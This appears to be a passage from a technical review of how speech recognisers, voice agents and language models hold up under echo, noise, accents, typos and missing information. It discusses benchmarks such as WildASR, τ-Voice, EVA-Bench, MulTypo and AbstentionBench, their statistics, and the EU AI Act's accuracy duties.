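$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)} .$$

By this measure, the newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet and perhaps less so. The comparison is somewhat unfair to accurate networks because their accuracy can fall further, while a classifier that is always wrong would show no drop.

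### Tail error and its elbow

Averages can also hide a small number of very bad transcripts. Tail error is the error on the worst cases, and Tay and colleagues measure it with the 90th percentile of the error rates of individual utterances:

$$P_{90}(s)=\min\{w:\Pr[\text{WER}_s\le w]\ge 0.9\}.$$

At severity $s$, at least nine in ten utterances have an error rate of $P_{90}(s)$ or lower. The "elbow" is the severity at which this curve starts to rise faster. One common way to find it is to draw a straight line between the ends of the curve and take the point that lies farthest below the line. The figures in this example are invented:

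| Time for echo to fade (seconds) | 90th-percentile WER | Straight line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 12% | 27.5% | 15.5 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 45% | **29** |
| 1.2 | 40% | 62.5% | 22.5 |
| 1.6 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The elbow is at 0.8 seconds. Tay and colleagues suggest using it to set the maximum distortion a product should accept, or to decide when the system should abstain.

However, the elbow depends on the range of the test. If the tester adds a measurement of 160% at 2.0 seconds, the straight line becomes steeper and the elbow moves to 1.2 seconds, even though the recogniser has not changed. The elbow also marks where errors accelerate, which may be well after they have become unacceptable. In this example, a developer who can tolerate a 90th-percentile error of 15% should set the limit below 0.8 seconds, wherever the elbow falls.

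### Hallucination error rate

WER counts words, so it can't distinguish a badly spelled but recognisable transcript from a fluent invention. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, introduced the hallucination error rate (HER), which looks at meaning:

$$\text{HER}=\frac{\text{utterances with a hallucination error}}{\text{all utterances}}.$$

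A language model, GPT-4o mini, compares each transcript with the correct text and labels it as a hallucination, another kind of error or no error. On one set of conversational speech, the recognisers wav2vec2 and Qwen2-Audio had fairly similar word error rates of 43.4% and 47.4%, but their hallucination error rates were 6.2% and 32.1%. Tay and colleagues use both measures for short, cut-off and mixed-language speech.

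HER scores are reported more precisely than the labels behind them justify. Atwany and colleagues checked the labels on 500 transcripts, chosen mainly for their high error rates. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, while two human annotators agreed 71% of the time. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed 78% of the time, so a second language model may repeat the first one's mistakes. A difference of a point or two in HER is therefore weak evidence that one recogniser is better.

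HER can also miss dangerous errors. Atwany and colleagues' detailed labels put similar-sounding errors in a separate category, so "turn on the stove" instead of "turn off the stove" might not count as a hallucination. Bogavelli and colleagues partly address this by checking names, dates and codes individually. A confirmation code with one wrong character barely affects WER, but the caller can't use it.

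### Sample size and differences between groups

Suppose a recogniser fails on 12% of 200 children's utterances and 6% of 200 adults' utterances. If all the utterances are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is

$$(0.12-0.06)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{200}+\frac{0.06\times0.94}{200}},$$

or about 0.4 to 11.6 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, so this looks like evidence of a real gap.

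Now suppose that the 200 utterances in each group came from 20 people who recorded 10 each. Recordings by the same person tend to succeed or fail together, because they share a voice and often a microphone. With $m$ utterances per speaker and a within-speaker correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+9\times0.2=2.8 .$$

The 200 utterances provide only as much information as about 71 independent ones, so the interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt{2.8}$, to about −3.3 to 15.3 points. This range includes zero, so the test no longer establishes that there is a gap. The best estimate is still 6 points, however, and the result does not show that the recogniser performs equally well for both groups.

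More recordings from the same people would do little to narrow the interval. Even with unlimited utterances from each of the 20 speakers per group, it would run from about −1.9 to 13.9 points. With 10 utterances per speaker, the study would need about 49 speakers per group for the interval to exclude zero, assuming the gap stayed the same. A study should therefore state how many people it recorded as well as how many utterances it tested.

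Tests with simulated callers have a similar problem with repeated scenarios. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) ran the same 100 bank-card calls three times for each of 11 voice agents. They warn that their error bars show variation between runs but leave out uncertainty about the choice of scenarios. They also counted the 57 of 3,300 calls that produced no verdict as failures. Excluding them would make an agent that often fails to connect look better than it is.

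Repeating a test is still worthwhile, because a system can pass a task once and then fail it. In EVA-Bench, the median gap between passing at least one of several attempts and passing all of them was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Artificial inputs and human baselines

Software can add a precise amount of echo to a recording but may leave out other features of a real room. Atwany and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their artificial distortions do not cover complex echoes. People in a noisy room also raise their voices and repeat themselves, which noise added afterwards can't reproduce. A smaller set of recordings from real kitchens would show whether the simulated results hold there.

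Simulated users also make errors. Bogavelli and colleagues had to rerun 12.0% of trials because the simulated caller made an error, usually by departing from its assigned behaviour. Without this check, they would have wrongly counted some of those trials as failures by the voice agent. Seven human reviewers judged 50 of the simulated airline calls and passed all of them for realism, natural sound and faithfulness to the caller's goal. That is reassuring about simulations of adult airline customers, but synthetic speech can be much easier to recognise than real speech, as Tay and colleagues found with children's voices.

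Testers often compare age groups using existing speech collections that differ in more than age. If the children spoke freely to a robot and the adults read sentences into a headset, a difference in error could come from the task or the microphone. Ideally, both groups would say the same sentences in the same room with the same equipment. If that isn't possible, the tester can at least match the recordings for length, vocabulary and noise.

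All of these tests need a human baseline on the same material, because it helps to separate avoidable errors from errors caused by lost information. If people do badly too, the tester should also check that the reference transcripts are right. The listeners need the same clips and context as the system, since someone who can replay a command five times has an advantage over a live assistant.

### Legal requirements and standards

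In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers' instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Under the Act, providers can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this.

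Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify which corruptions or severities to test, or a maximum error rate. It tasks the Commission with encouraging the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy or robustness. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions as one way to demonstrate compliance, but this is the institute's interpretation and is not part of the law.

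These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them after delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A kitchen speaker that only sets timers would probably not count as high-risk.

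According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the full high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, which probably includes many robots. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards describes methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The first part, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish that a network's answer stays the same across a whole range of inputs, for example every change in brightness up to 10%. An ordinary test checks only the changes that the tester tried. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large models, and they require a mathematical description of the degradation,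 which nobody has in full for something like a greasy lens.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers in road vehicles that arise without any component breaking. For example, a camera may work as its maker intended and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. Under the standard, developers identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test the known ones and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The same approach would suit household robots, although the standard does not cover them.

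## Controlled experiments with degraded speech

For the distortion tests in WildASR, Tay and colleagues used recordings of conversations and of people reading sentences aloud, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They tested seven speech recognition systems: OpenAI's Whisper Large V3 and GPT-4o Transcribe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, Deepgram's Nova 2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe V1.

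### What the five distortions do to a voice

In a room with an echo, the microphone picks up each sound first directly from the speaker's mouth and then, slightly later, as reflections from the walls, floor and ceiling. The reflections of a loud vowel can cover the quieter consonant that follows, which makes "cat" and "cap" hard to tell apart.

Distance makes this worse because the direct sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, while the reflections are about equally loud throughout the room. At 16 metres, the largest distance in WildASR, the direct sound is therefore about 12 decibels weaker relative to the reflections than at 4 metres.

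Both codecs in the telephone test discard frequencies above 4,000 hertz, which carry much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f". G.711, used for landlines and many internet calls, also rounds each sample to one of 256 levels. GSM, used in older mobile phones, compresses the voice much further by sending a compact description of it instead of the waveform.

For the noise-gap test, Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech, without covering any words. Each burst lasted 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, adding between 0.6 and 2 seconds of noise to a recording. They chose this test because earlier research had linked invented text to long stretches without speech.

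Clipping in WildASR flattens the highest 40% of amplitude values, and the software then turns the volume back up. The flattened peaks add frequencies the speaker never produced. These overlap with the frequencies of speech, so a simple filter can't remove them.

### How single systems distort the averages

The table gives error rates in English. The medians and worst cases come from the results that Tay and colleagues published for each system on read speech.

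| Distortion | Read speech, mean | Read speech, median | Read speech, worst system | Conversation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 3.6% | 6.0% (Nova 2) | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 5.1% | 31.0% (Nova 2) | 31.9% |
| Distance | 15.8% | 6.5% | 71.0% (Nova 2) | 26.0% |
| Phone (G.711) | 10.4% | 4.2% | 48.3% (Qwen2-Audio) | 20.5% |
| Phone (GSM) | 5.2% | 4.3% | 8.8% (Qwen2-Audio) | 22.9% |
| Noise gaps | 6.7% | 5.5% | 11.3% (Scribe V1) | 87.6% |
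| Clipping | 15.6% | 8.5% | 60.4% (Nova 2) | 30.6% |

On read speech, distance raised the average error rate from 4.1% to 15.8%, with most of the increase coming from Nova 2, which got 71.0% of words wrong. The other six systems had error rates between 5.1% and 8.9%, with a mean of 6.6%. Nova 2 also accounts for much of the increase in errors from echo and clipping. A typical system in this test handled a single distortion of read English fairly well, so the more important question for a developer is whether their own system is an exception.

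Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 48.3% on G.711 recordings but only 8.8% with GSM, which discards more of the voice. G.711 also did no harm to its Chinese transcripts. Lost information can't explain this pattern, so the model was probably unstable on this particular kind of input.

Good results in one language may not hold in another. Distance barely affected Qwen2-Audio's error rate in Chinese, which rose from 9.1% to 10.1%, but in Korean the rate rose from 12.7% to 57.0%.

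Noise gaps had by far the largest effect on conversations. The mean error rate was 87.6% in English, 138.7% in Japanese and 140.5% in Korean, but only 24.9% in Chinese. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed the number of characters spoken, so the Korean transcripts must have contained, on average, at least 40 invented characters for every 100 spoken.

The breakdown by system covers only read speech, so it isn't clear whether one or two systems also drive these averages. However, Gemini 3 Pro, which was among the best on clean read sentences, had an error rate of 61.2% across the four languages, so the problem isn't confined to weak systems. The mean for all seven was about 98% if each language counts equally, so some of the others must have done much worse. It is also uncertain why conversation is affected so much more. Tay and colleagues point to its greater variability. Another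 possible reason is that a half-finished phrase gives a recogniser little indication that more speech will follow the noise.

### Why short and cut-off speech leads to invented words

People often answer an assistant with a single word such as "yeah" or "stop". Tay and colleagues tested English utterances of fewer than six words, averaging 1.2 seconds. Error rates ranged from 38.7% for GPT-4o Transcribe to 73.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. One system responded to "Yeah" with an apology that it could not listen to audio files.

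This is partly arithmetic, since one wrong word in a one-word reply is an error rate of 100%. But depending on the system, 20.5% to 38.5% of the transcripts counted as hallucinations.

Tay and colleagues suggest three reasons. A short clip contains little evidence, so the prior has more influence. The software that detects when someone starts talking may remove the first quarter of a second of speech, which is a small part of a ten-second sentence but can be most of the word "stop". Finally, developers often drop very short clips from training data or give them less weight, so the models learn less from them.

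For the cut-off test, the team edited recordings by hand to end mid-sentence or mid-word, and counted only the remaining words as correct. One system completed "so Putin took the" with a plausible ending about Putin taking the measure of the West. Another turned "who identified" into "I don't know if I can."

Every system did better on cut-off English than on short English. Six of the seven had error rates between 10.6% and 15.3%. GPT-4o Transcribe, the best on short utterances, was the worst here at 38.1%. The share of transcripts with hallucinations ranged from 6.1% to 12.4%, which is still high for an assistant that acts on its transcripts.

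Some error rates in other languages exceeded 100%. Whisper reached 154.1% on short Japanese utterances, and Qwen2-Audio reached 102.6% on short Korean ones. Only 9.4% of Whisper's short Japanese transcripts counted as hallucinations, but the error rate pools characters across all utterances, so a few transcripts with many invented characters can push it this high. If 95 of 100 five-character utterances are transcribed perfectly and the other five each gain 150 invented characters, the overall rate is 750/500, or 150%.

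The human error rate of 4.7% on WildASR shows that most of the information was still in the recordings. But the team removed unintelligible recordings before adding distortions, and they report a single average instead of a figure for each condition, so people may also have struggled with the harshest settings, such as a voice 16 metres away.

### Newer recognisers, accents and real background noise

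*Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recogniser set-ups on questions that customers might ask a bank. The researchers, who work at the British bank NatWest, recorded 90 people with Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British accents. They made all the recordings in quiet surroundings and degraded them afterwards with software.

Averaged over the set-ups, the word error rate was 6.0% on clean recordings, 9.8% with echo, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a simulated telephone line and 20.0% when other people were talking at the same time. The highest rate, 28.6%, came from a condition that combined the simulated effects of a poor device, a codec and a fainter voice. That combination is closer to a real bad call than any single distortion, but the result doesn't show which part caused the errors.

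The accent gaps were smaller than the title suggests. In ten of the 11 set-ups, average error rates across all conditions differed by only 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points between the best and worst accent groups, and southern English speakers were not consistently the easiest to understand. The exception was the recogniser Qwen3-ASR when it received audio in one-second chunks, as it would in a live assistant. Its error rate was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for each of the other groups. The Scottish error rate fell to 11.4% when the model could process a whole recording at once. The need to respond quickly therefore seems to have caused the gap, and a test on complete recordings would have missed it.

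*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) used English clips from online videos to test how well 40 speech recognition systems handle real background noise. Several of the systems are newer than those in WildASR. The researchers work at Hume AI, which sells voice technology. The ten best systems overall had error rates of 12.5% to 19.5% on clips with background noise such as crowds, traffic and restaurants, but only 2.6% to 4.0% on clips with music. One reason may be that background chatter is itself speech, which is hard to separate from the words that should be transcribed, while most of the music was instrumental. But the noise and music clips came from different videos, and the music clips may have been clearer because people who make videos usually add music afterwards and keep it quiet.

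The ten best systems had error rates between 6.5% and 8.8% on the Hume AI conversations, far below the 19.9% average in WildASR. Newer models probably explain some of the difference, and the recordings may too, because each speaker had a separate audio channel.

Ayllon and colleagues also found signs that some systems had memorised public test recordings. They silenced names and numbers in recordings from VoxPopuli, a widely used collection, and some models wrote the missing words anyway. Most of the 11 models they checked showed evidence of tuning to the benchmark on at least one of four tests. The read sentences in WildASR also come from a public collection, so some of its scores may be better than the same systems would achieve on new recordings.

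Faster speech can do more harm than noise. Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *PAREDA*, recorded academic discussions and either added white noise or played the speech 1.5 times as fast. On the Australian recordings, the error rate of the recogniser CrisperWhisper rose from 5.1% to 10.9% with noise and to 25.6% at the higher speed. The evidence is thin because each of the three accents had only one speaker. CrisperWhisper also had an advantage on the original recordings, since the team made the reference transcripts by correcting its output.

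### From wrong words to failed tasks

Haq and colleagues also had a language model turn each transcript into a request to the bank's software. Set-ups with lower word error rates generally produced more correct requests (correlation −0.93). But which words a recogniser gets wrong can matter more than how many. Qwen3-ASR in its chunked form had a word error rate of 49.8% when another person was talking loudly in the background, yet 67% of the resulting requests were correct because most of its errors were filler words.

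Small errors in numbers were more dangerous than errors that garbled the whole request. Recognisers sometimes turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six", so a customer who asked about 60 days of spending would get a total for 16 or 6 days, with no sign that it was wrong. When a recogniser turned "How much have I spent at Tesco" into "Hi Monte Santesco", the assistant gave no answer, so the customer at least knew to ask again.

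Entire conversations are harder still. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers telephoned voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the 114 retail tasks, the agent had to identify the caller, follow the shop's rules and carry out requests such as an exchange or a cancellation. It passed only if it left the shop's database in the correct state and gave the caller the required information.

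| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Realistic turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Even the clean condition included telephone compression. GPT-5 succeeded 81% of the time on the same tasks in text, so the voice agents were well behind even without background noise or accented callers. The gap could also have causes other than hearing, because GPT-5 is a different model and had time to reason before it answered.

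Noise reduced the mean success rate by only 4 points. Performance fell more with realistic turn-taking, in which callers interrupted, coughed, murmured "mm-hmm" or said "hold on" to someone else. OpenAI's agent correctly ignored such sounds only 6% of the time in the full test. A system can therefore recognize every word and still fail because it responds to the wrong ones.

xAI's agent did 4 points better with realistic turn-taking than without it. That is a gain of about five tasks out of 114. With a success rate near 50%, the standard error for that many tasks is almost 5 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. The mean loss from noise is also small by this standard, although all three agents did slightly worse.

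The accents had the largest average effect, but nearly all of it came from OpenAI's and xAI's systems. The voices were synthetic, and Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative rather than definitive. The callers' personas also changed with their accents, which could account for some of the loss.

Two people reviewed 48 failed calls from tasks that most agents completed with clean audio but not under realistic conditions. They attributed 16 failures to the agent mishearing something and another 16 to its reasoning. The most common obstacle was identifying the caller. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even after the caller had spelled them out, and they could do nothing else without the right account.

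In EVA-Bench, Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 voice agents on 90 scenarios, adding a French accent, café noise or both to simulated callers' speech while keeping the persona the same. Among the seven agents that were chained pipelines, task completion fell by an average of 10 points with the accent, 10 with noise and 19 with both. Across these pipelines, success on clean calls correlated strongly (0.93) with how accurately the recogniser transcribed names, dates and codes.

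### Whether direct speech models solve the problem

Tay and colleagues discuss the view that explicit transcription may become unnecessary because newer models take in speech and answer in speech. Transcription errors can't affect a model that doesn't use a transcript.

EVA-Bench provides the best evidence for this view. On clean calls, the three direct speech-to-speech models completed about 52% of tasks, and the seven pipelines averaged 51%. When the caller had both an accent and background noise, the direct models' average success changed by less than 5 points, while the pipelines' fell by 19. The accent alone caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of the direct models. Noise still disrupted their timing, for example by making them interrupt or respond late.

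Direct models don't have to transcribe the whole conversation, but many tasks still require exact text at some point. To look up an account, a direct model has to enter the caller's name or order number exactly, and if it has misheard a character, the search fails as it would in a pipeline. All three agents in τ-Voice take in audio directly, and reviewers still traced 26 of the 91 failed calls they examined to the agent mishearing the caller.

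The size of direct models' advantage over pipelines is also uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 had no significant loss of accuracy with the French accent in EVA-Bench but lost 11 points with the accents in τ-Voice. The two experiments used different voices, tasks and personas, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. The pipelines in EVA-Bench also used different language models from the direct models, and the two most robust pipelines behaved much like the direct models. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, which matched the language models, found that older direct models generally lost more accuracy than pipelines under background chatter.

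Direct models might have another advantage because they can hear tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. Ayllon and colleagues tested 15 voice agents, ten direct and five pipelines, with either the caller's audio or only the words. On nine natural scenarios, four agents responded better with the audio and ten responded worse. On ten scripted scenarios, ten did better and five did worse. Nine agents did better with the audio on one set and worse on the other, and with so few scenarios, the test can't show that hearing the tone helps.

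On balance, direct models seem to make moderate noise and at least some accents less harmful, but they still make errors in names and numbers and may make those errors harder to find. Tay and colleagues point out that developers can use a transcript to check which words the system recognized, which is one reason to keep producing one even if the model doesn't need it.

### From simulated rooms to homes and streets

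WildASR's averages for distance and echo combine mild settings with harsher ones, including distances of 8 and 16 metres and an echo that takes 1.6 seconds to fade. Few kitchens are 8 metres long, and such an echo is more typical of a large hall. The 15.8% error rate for distant speech is therefore not an estimate for a kitchen speaker, which would require knowing how far away people usually stand.

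These tests also send sound files straight to the recogniser. Many smart speakers have several microphones and software that focuses on the person talking, which could make them more accurate than the tests suggest. But a real device must also detect its wake word and the end of the user's speech, and both steps can fail. WildASR leaves out people talking over each other and the faults of live streaming. Its simulated room also has a fixed microphone, whereas someone walking down a street moves the phone, and wind may blow across it.

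The clips from online videos contain real noise, but the people who published those videos probably rejected takes in which the speech was hard to follow. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated callers have perfect memories and more patience than real customers. A real caller might hang up after spelling a name twice, which would lower the success rate, or move to a quieter room and succeed on the next attempt.

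## Controlled experiments with misspelled and incomplete text

Typed messages avoid the problems of microphones and codecs, but people misspell words and leave things out. A misspelled message usually still contains what the user meant, but the model can't recover a fact the user never mentioned, so experiments with incomplete text test how it responds to the missing information.

### How a typo changes the input

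Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list, and replaces each token with a number. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. Common words usually have their own token, while the tokenizer splits rarer strings into several shorter tokens.

Suppose the list contains "fever", "fe", "v" and "re", but not "fevre". A user who spells "fever" correctly sends one token. If the user swaps the last two letters, the tokenizer produces three tokens, "fe", "v" and "re", none of which has anything to do with illness. The model has to work out what they mean together from the surrounding words and from similar misspellings in its training data. (Real tokenizers differ in how they split a given word.)

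A reader of "I have a fevre and a sore throat" can easily tell that "fevre" means "fever", but if someone types "25 mg" instead of "15 mg", the message may contain no sign of the mistake. Most of the experiments described here therefore leave numbers unchanged. Their results cover typos that a careful reader could usually correct and leave out some of the most dangerous ones.

### Realistic typos in several languages

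Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, introduced MulTypo, a program that imitates slips on a physical keyboard. It replaces a letter with a neighbouring one, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two letters that different hands would type. Longer words attract more typos, so the program picks a word $w$ of $|w|$ letters with probability

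$$\frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{w'}\sqrt{|w'|}},$$

which makes a nine-letter word 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. People who read 15 English sentences with these typos judged 10 of them natural on average, compared with about 5 of 15 when the program ignored the keyboard layout.

The team tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The effect of typos depended heavily on the task. With typos in 10% of words, the Qwen models' average score on reading questions fell from just over 50% to about 45%, but they were almost as good as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On mathematical word problems, their score fell from about 40% to 27% when 70% of words had typos. Few people make that many typos, so the 10% results are a better guide to ordinary use.

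Larger models were not clearly more robust to typos. At a typo rate of 10%, the smallest and largest Gemma models both lost a little over 2 points. That was 9.9% of the smallest model's score but only 3.7% of the largest's, because the largest started from a much higher score (about 61 against 24). Among the Qwen models, the smallest and largest both lost 5.7% of their scores.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the losses from typos. The tuned Gemma models' scores on the mathematical problems fell from about 48% to 33% when 40% of words had typos, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as untuned ones. Scores for Gemma and Qwen also rose with up to three solved examples in the prompt, but the gap between clean and misspelled questions hardly changed.

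Typos did more harm in some languages than in others. At a 10% typo rate, Qwen's average score fell from 62.3 to 58.8 in English and from 38.3 to 31.6 in Bengali. A lack of training data may explain the Bengali result, but Gemma also lost almost 7 points in Russian, which has plenty of it. Gemma's score in English rose by about 1 point, which suggests differences of that size are noise.

The results also depend on where the typos come from. One Gemma model scored 38.8% on the mathematical problems when MulTypo had altered 70% of the words, but only 16.4% with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history. Some of the Wikipedia errors change whole words, which can remove information as well as distort it. In 12 of 15 such comparisons, MulTypo lowered scores less than both the Wikipedia errors and random typos did. MulTypo doesn't cover phones, where autocorrect can turn a recognisable typo into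 a correctly spelled but wrong word.

### Second-language English and typos together

In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined MulTypo with software that rewrites standard English as a beginner might write it. Its rules imitate speakers of eight first languages, including Arabic, French and Mandarin. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with the second-language results averaged over the eight languages.

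| Model | Clean | Typos in 10% of words | Typos in 70% | Second-language English | Second-language English, typos in 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 80.8% | 70.4% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 67.2% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 68.6% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 58.7% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 42.2% |

GPT-5.2 lost less than 1 point when a tenth of the words had typos, but 15 points when the questions were rewritten in beginner's English. Part of the larger loss may have occurred because the rewriting removed information needed to answer. An exam question about law or chemistry can depend on a distinction that is hard to express with a beginner's vocabulary. Liu and colleagues treat the rewritten questions as equivalent in meaning, but they didn't test whether people could still answer them.

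Typos and second-language English together always did more harm than either alone. For Llama-3-8B, the combined loss of 27 points was well below the sum of the separate losses, about 40 points. For GPT-5.2, the table shows a combined loss of 19.7 points, close to the sum of the separate losses of 15.3 and 4.9 points. The paper's text reports a much larger interaction for GPT-5.2, which the accuracies in the table don't support.

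GPT-5.2's score on IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys precise instructions, fell from 78.4% to 52.9% when 70% of the words had typos. The drop may exaggerate the problem because a program checks the answers by fixed rules. If an instruction asks for a certain keyword and the keyword is misspelled, a model that copies it exactly could fail. On AlpacaFarm, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer, the same typo rate lowered GPT-5.2's win rate only from 92.2% to 91.4%.

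### What typos do inside a model

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked at how typos change a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token on the way to an answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=Dz .$$

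Training keeps the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while pushing most entries of $z$ to zero. Each nonzero entry is an active feature, which the team interprets as a concept. An input that needs many active features is probably unlike the model's training data.

The first experiment used a small model trained on simple stories without typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the text was split. When every word had a typo, the model still activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text. Unfamiliar spelling alone therefore disturbs the model's internal processing, and splitting words into odd tokens is only part of the problem.

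The larger Llama 3.1 8B also activated more features as typos increased, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of words had typos. Suresh and colleagues describe the extra features as largely spurious. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that extra features and wrong answers increase together, not that the features cause the errors.

Memorisation may account for some of the fall in accuracy. MMLU has been public for years, so models may have seen its questions in training, and a typo could interfere with recalling the answer. The team therefore repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to avoid questions that models have already seen. With typos in 75% of words, GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 68.8% on MMLU but only from 65.3% to 59.5% on MMLU-CF, a loss less than half as large. Memorisation would also explain why more than half of the loss on MMLU appeared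 at a typo rate of only 5%. If memorisation does contribute, experiments on well-known public tests, including the one with GPT-5.2, may overstate how much typos matter for new questions.

### Style and format in patient messages

Unlike exam answers, medical advice often has to be judged by its consistency. If two messages describe the same symptoms but one is more informal, the advice should be the same. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tests this by changing the patient's gender, the writing style or the format of clinical case descriptions. Language models and people then both judge whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they need further clinical resources.

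The human answers matter because a new format can hide or play down a symptom, although the style changes leave the clinical content alone. If human judgments shift in the same way as the model's, the new advice may be a reasonable response to a less informative message. According to *The MedPerturb Dataset*, the results add to existing concerns about fairness in clinical uses of language models.

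Averages can hide such changes here too. If informal wording makes a model wrongly tell five of every hundred patients to stay at home and wrongly call in five others, the proportion told to stay at home is unchanged, but five people who needed a visit may go without treatment because of how they wrote.

Extra content can mislead a model too, and correcting the spelling would not prevent this. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that language models handle slang and typos better than older software, but that they sometimes gave too much weight to misleading details in a patient's history.

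### Guessing, asking and declining

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a dog owner says a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. An assistant can guess, ask for the weight or decline to answer.

If the assistant guesses that the dog weighs 20 kg, it will recommend 100 mg. If the dog actually weighs 8 kg, the prescribed dose is 40 mg, so the owner would give two and a half times that amount. The answer looks complete, so the owner may not notice that the weight was a guess. If the assistant asks for the weight, the owner has to send one more message. If it declines to answer, it avoids the overdose, but the owner still doesn't know what to do.

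An assistant can also answer conditionally, by telling the owner to multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by 5 mg. This is often better than refusing because the user can fill in the missing number without another exchange. It works less well when many facts are missing, since the list of conditions becomes too long to use.

Guessing is sometimes better than asking. Someone who requests a pancake recipe without saying how many people it's for probably prefers a recipe for four to a question. In general, Chow's rule is to ask when the expected harm of a wrong guess exceeds the inconvenience of asking.

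### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a necessary fact or leave the user's intention unclear, while others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. For some math questions, the team deleted everything before the final question. A problem about a boy making snowballs might read only "How long will it take before he has 60 snowballs?", with no mention of how fast he makes them.

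The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Asking for the missing fact, expressing uncertainty and declining all count as abstention, so high recall doesn't show that a model asks useful questions. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels in 88% of a sample, so small differences between models are unreliable.

The tested models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which are now old. Recall ranged from almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions, to almost perfect on a set of questions with no known answer. Model size made little difference, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

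Kirichenko and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that their developers had trained to reason step by step. The training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training made the models more accurate on answerable questions. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then gave a definite answer.

Raising the reasoning budget of one of these models from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. Results for o1 were mixed, so this may not hold for every reasoning model. The 24% figure also comes from only two pairs of models.

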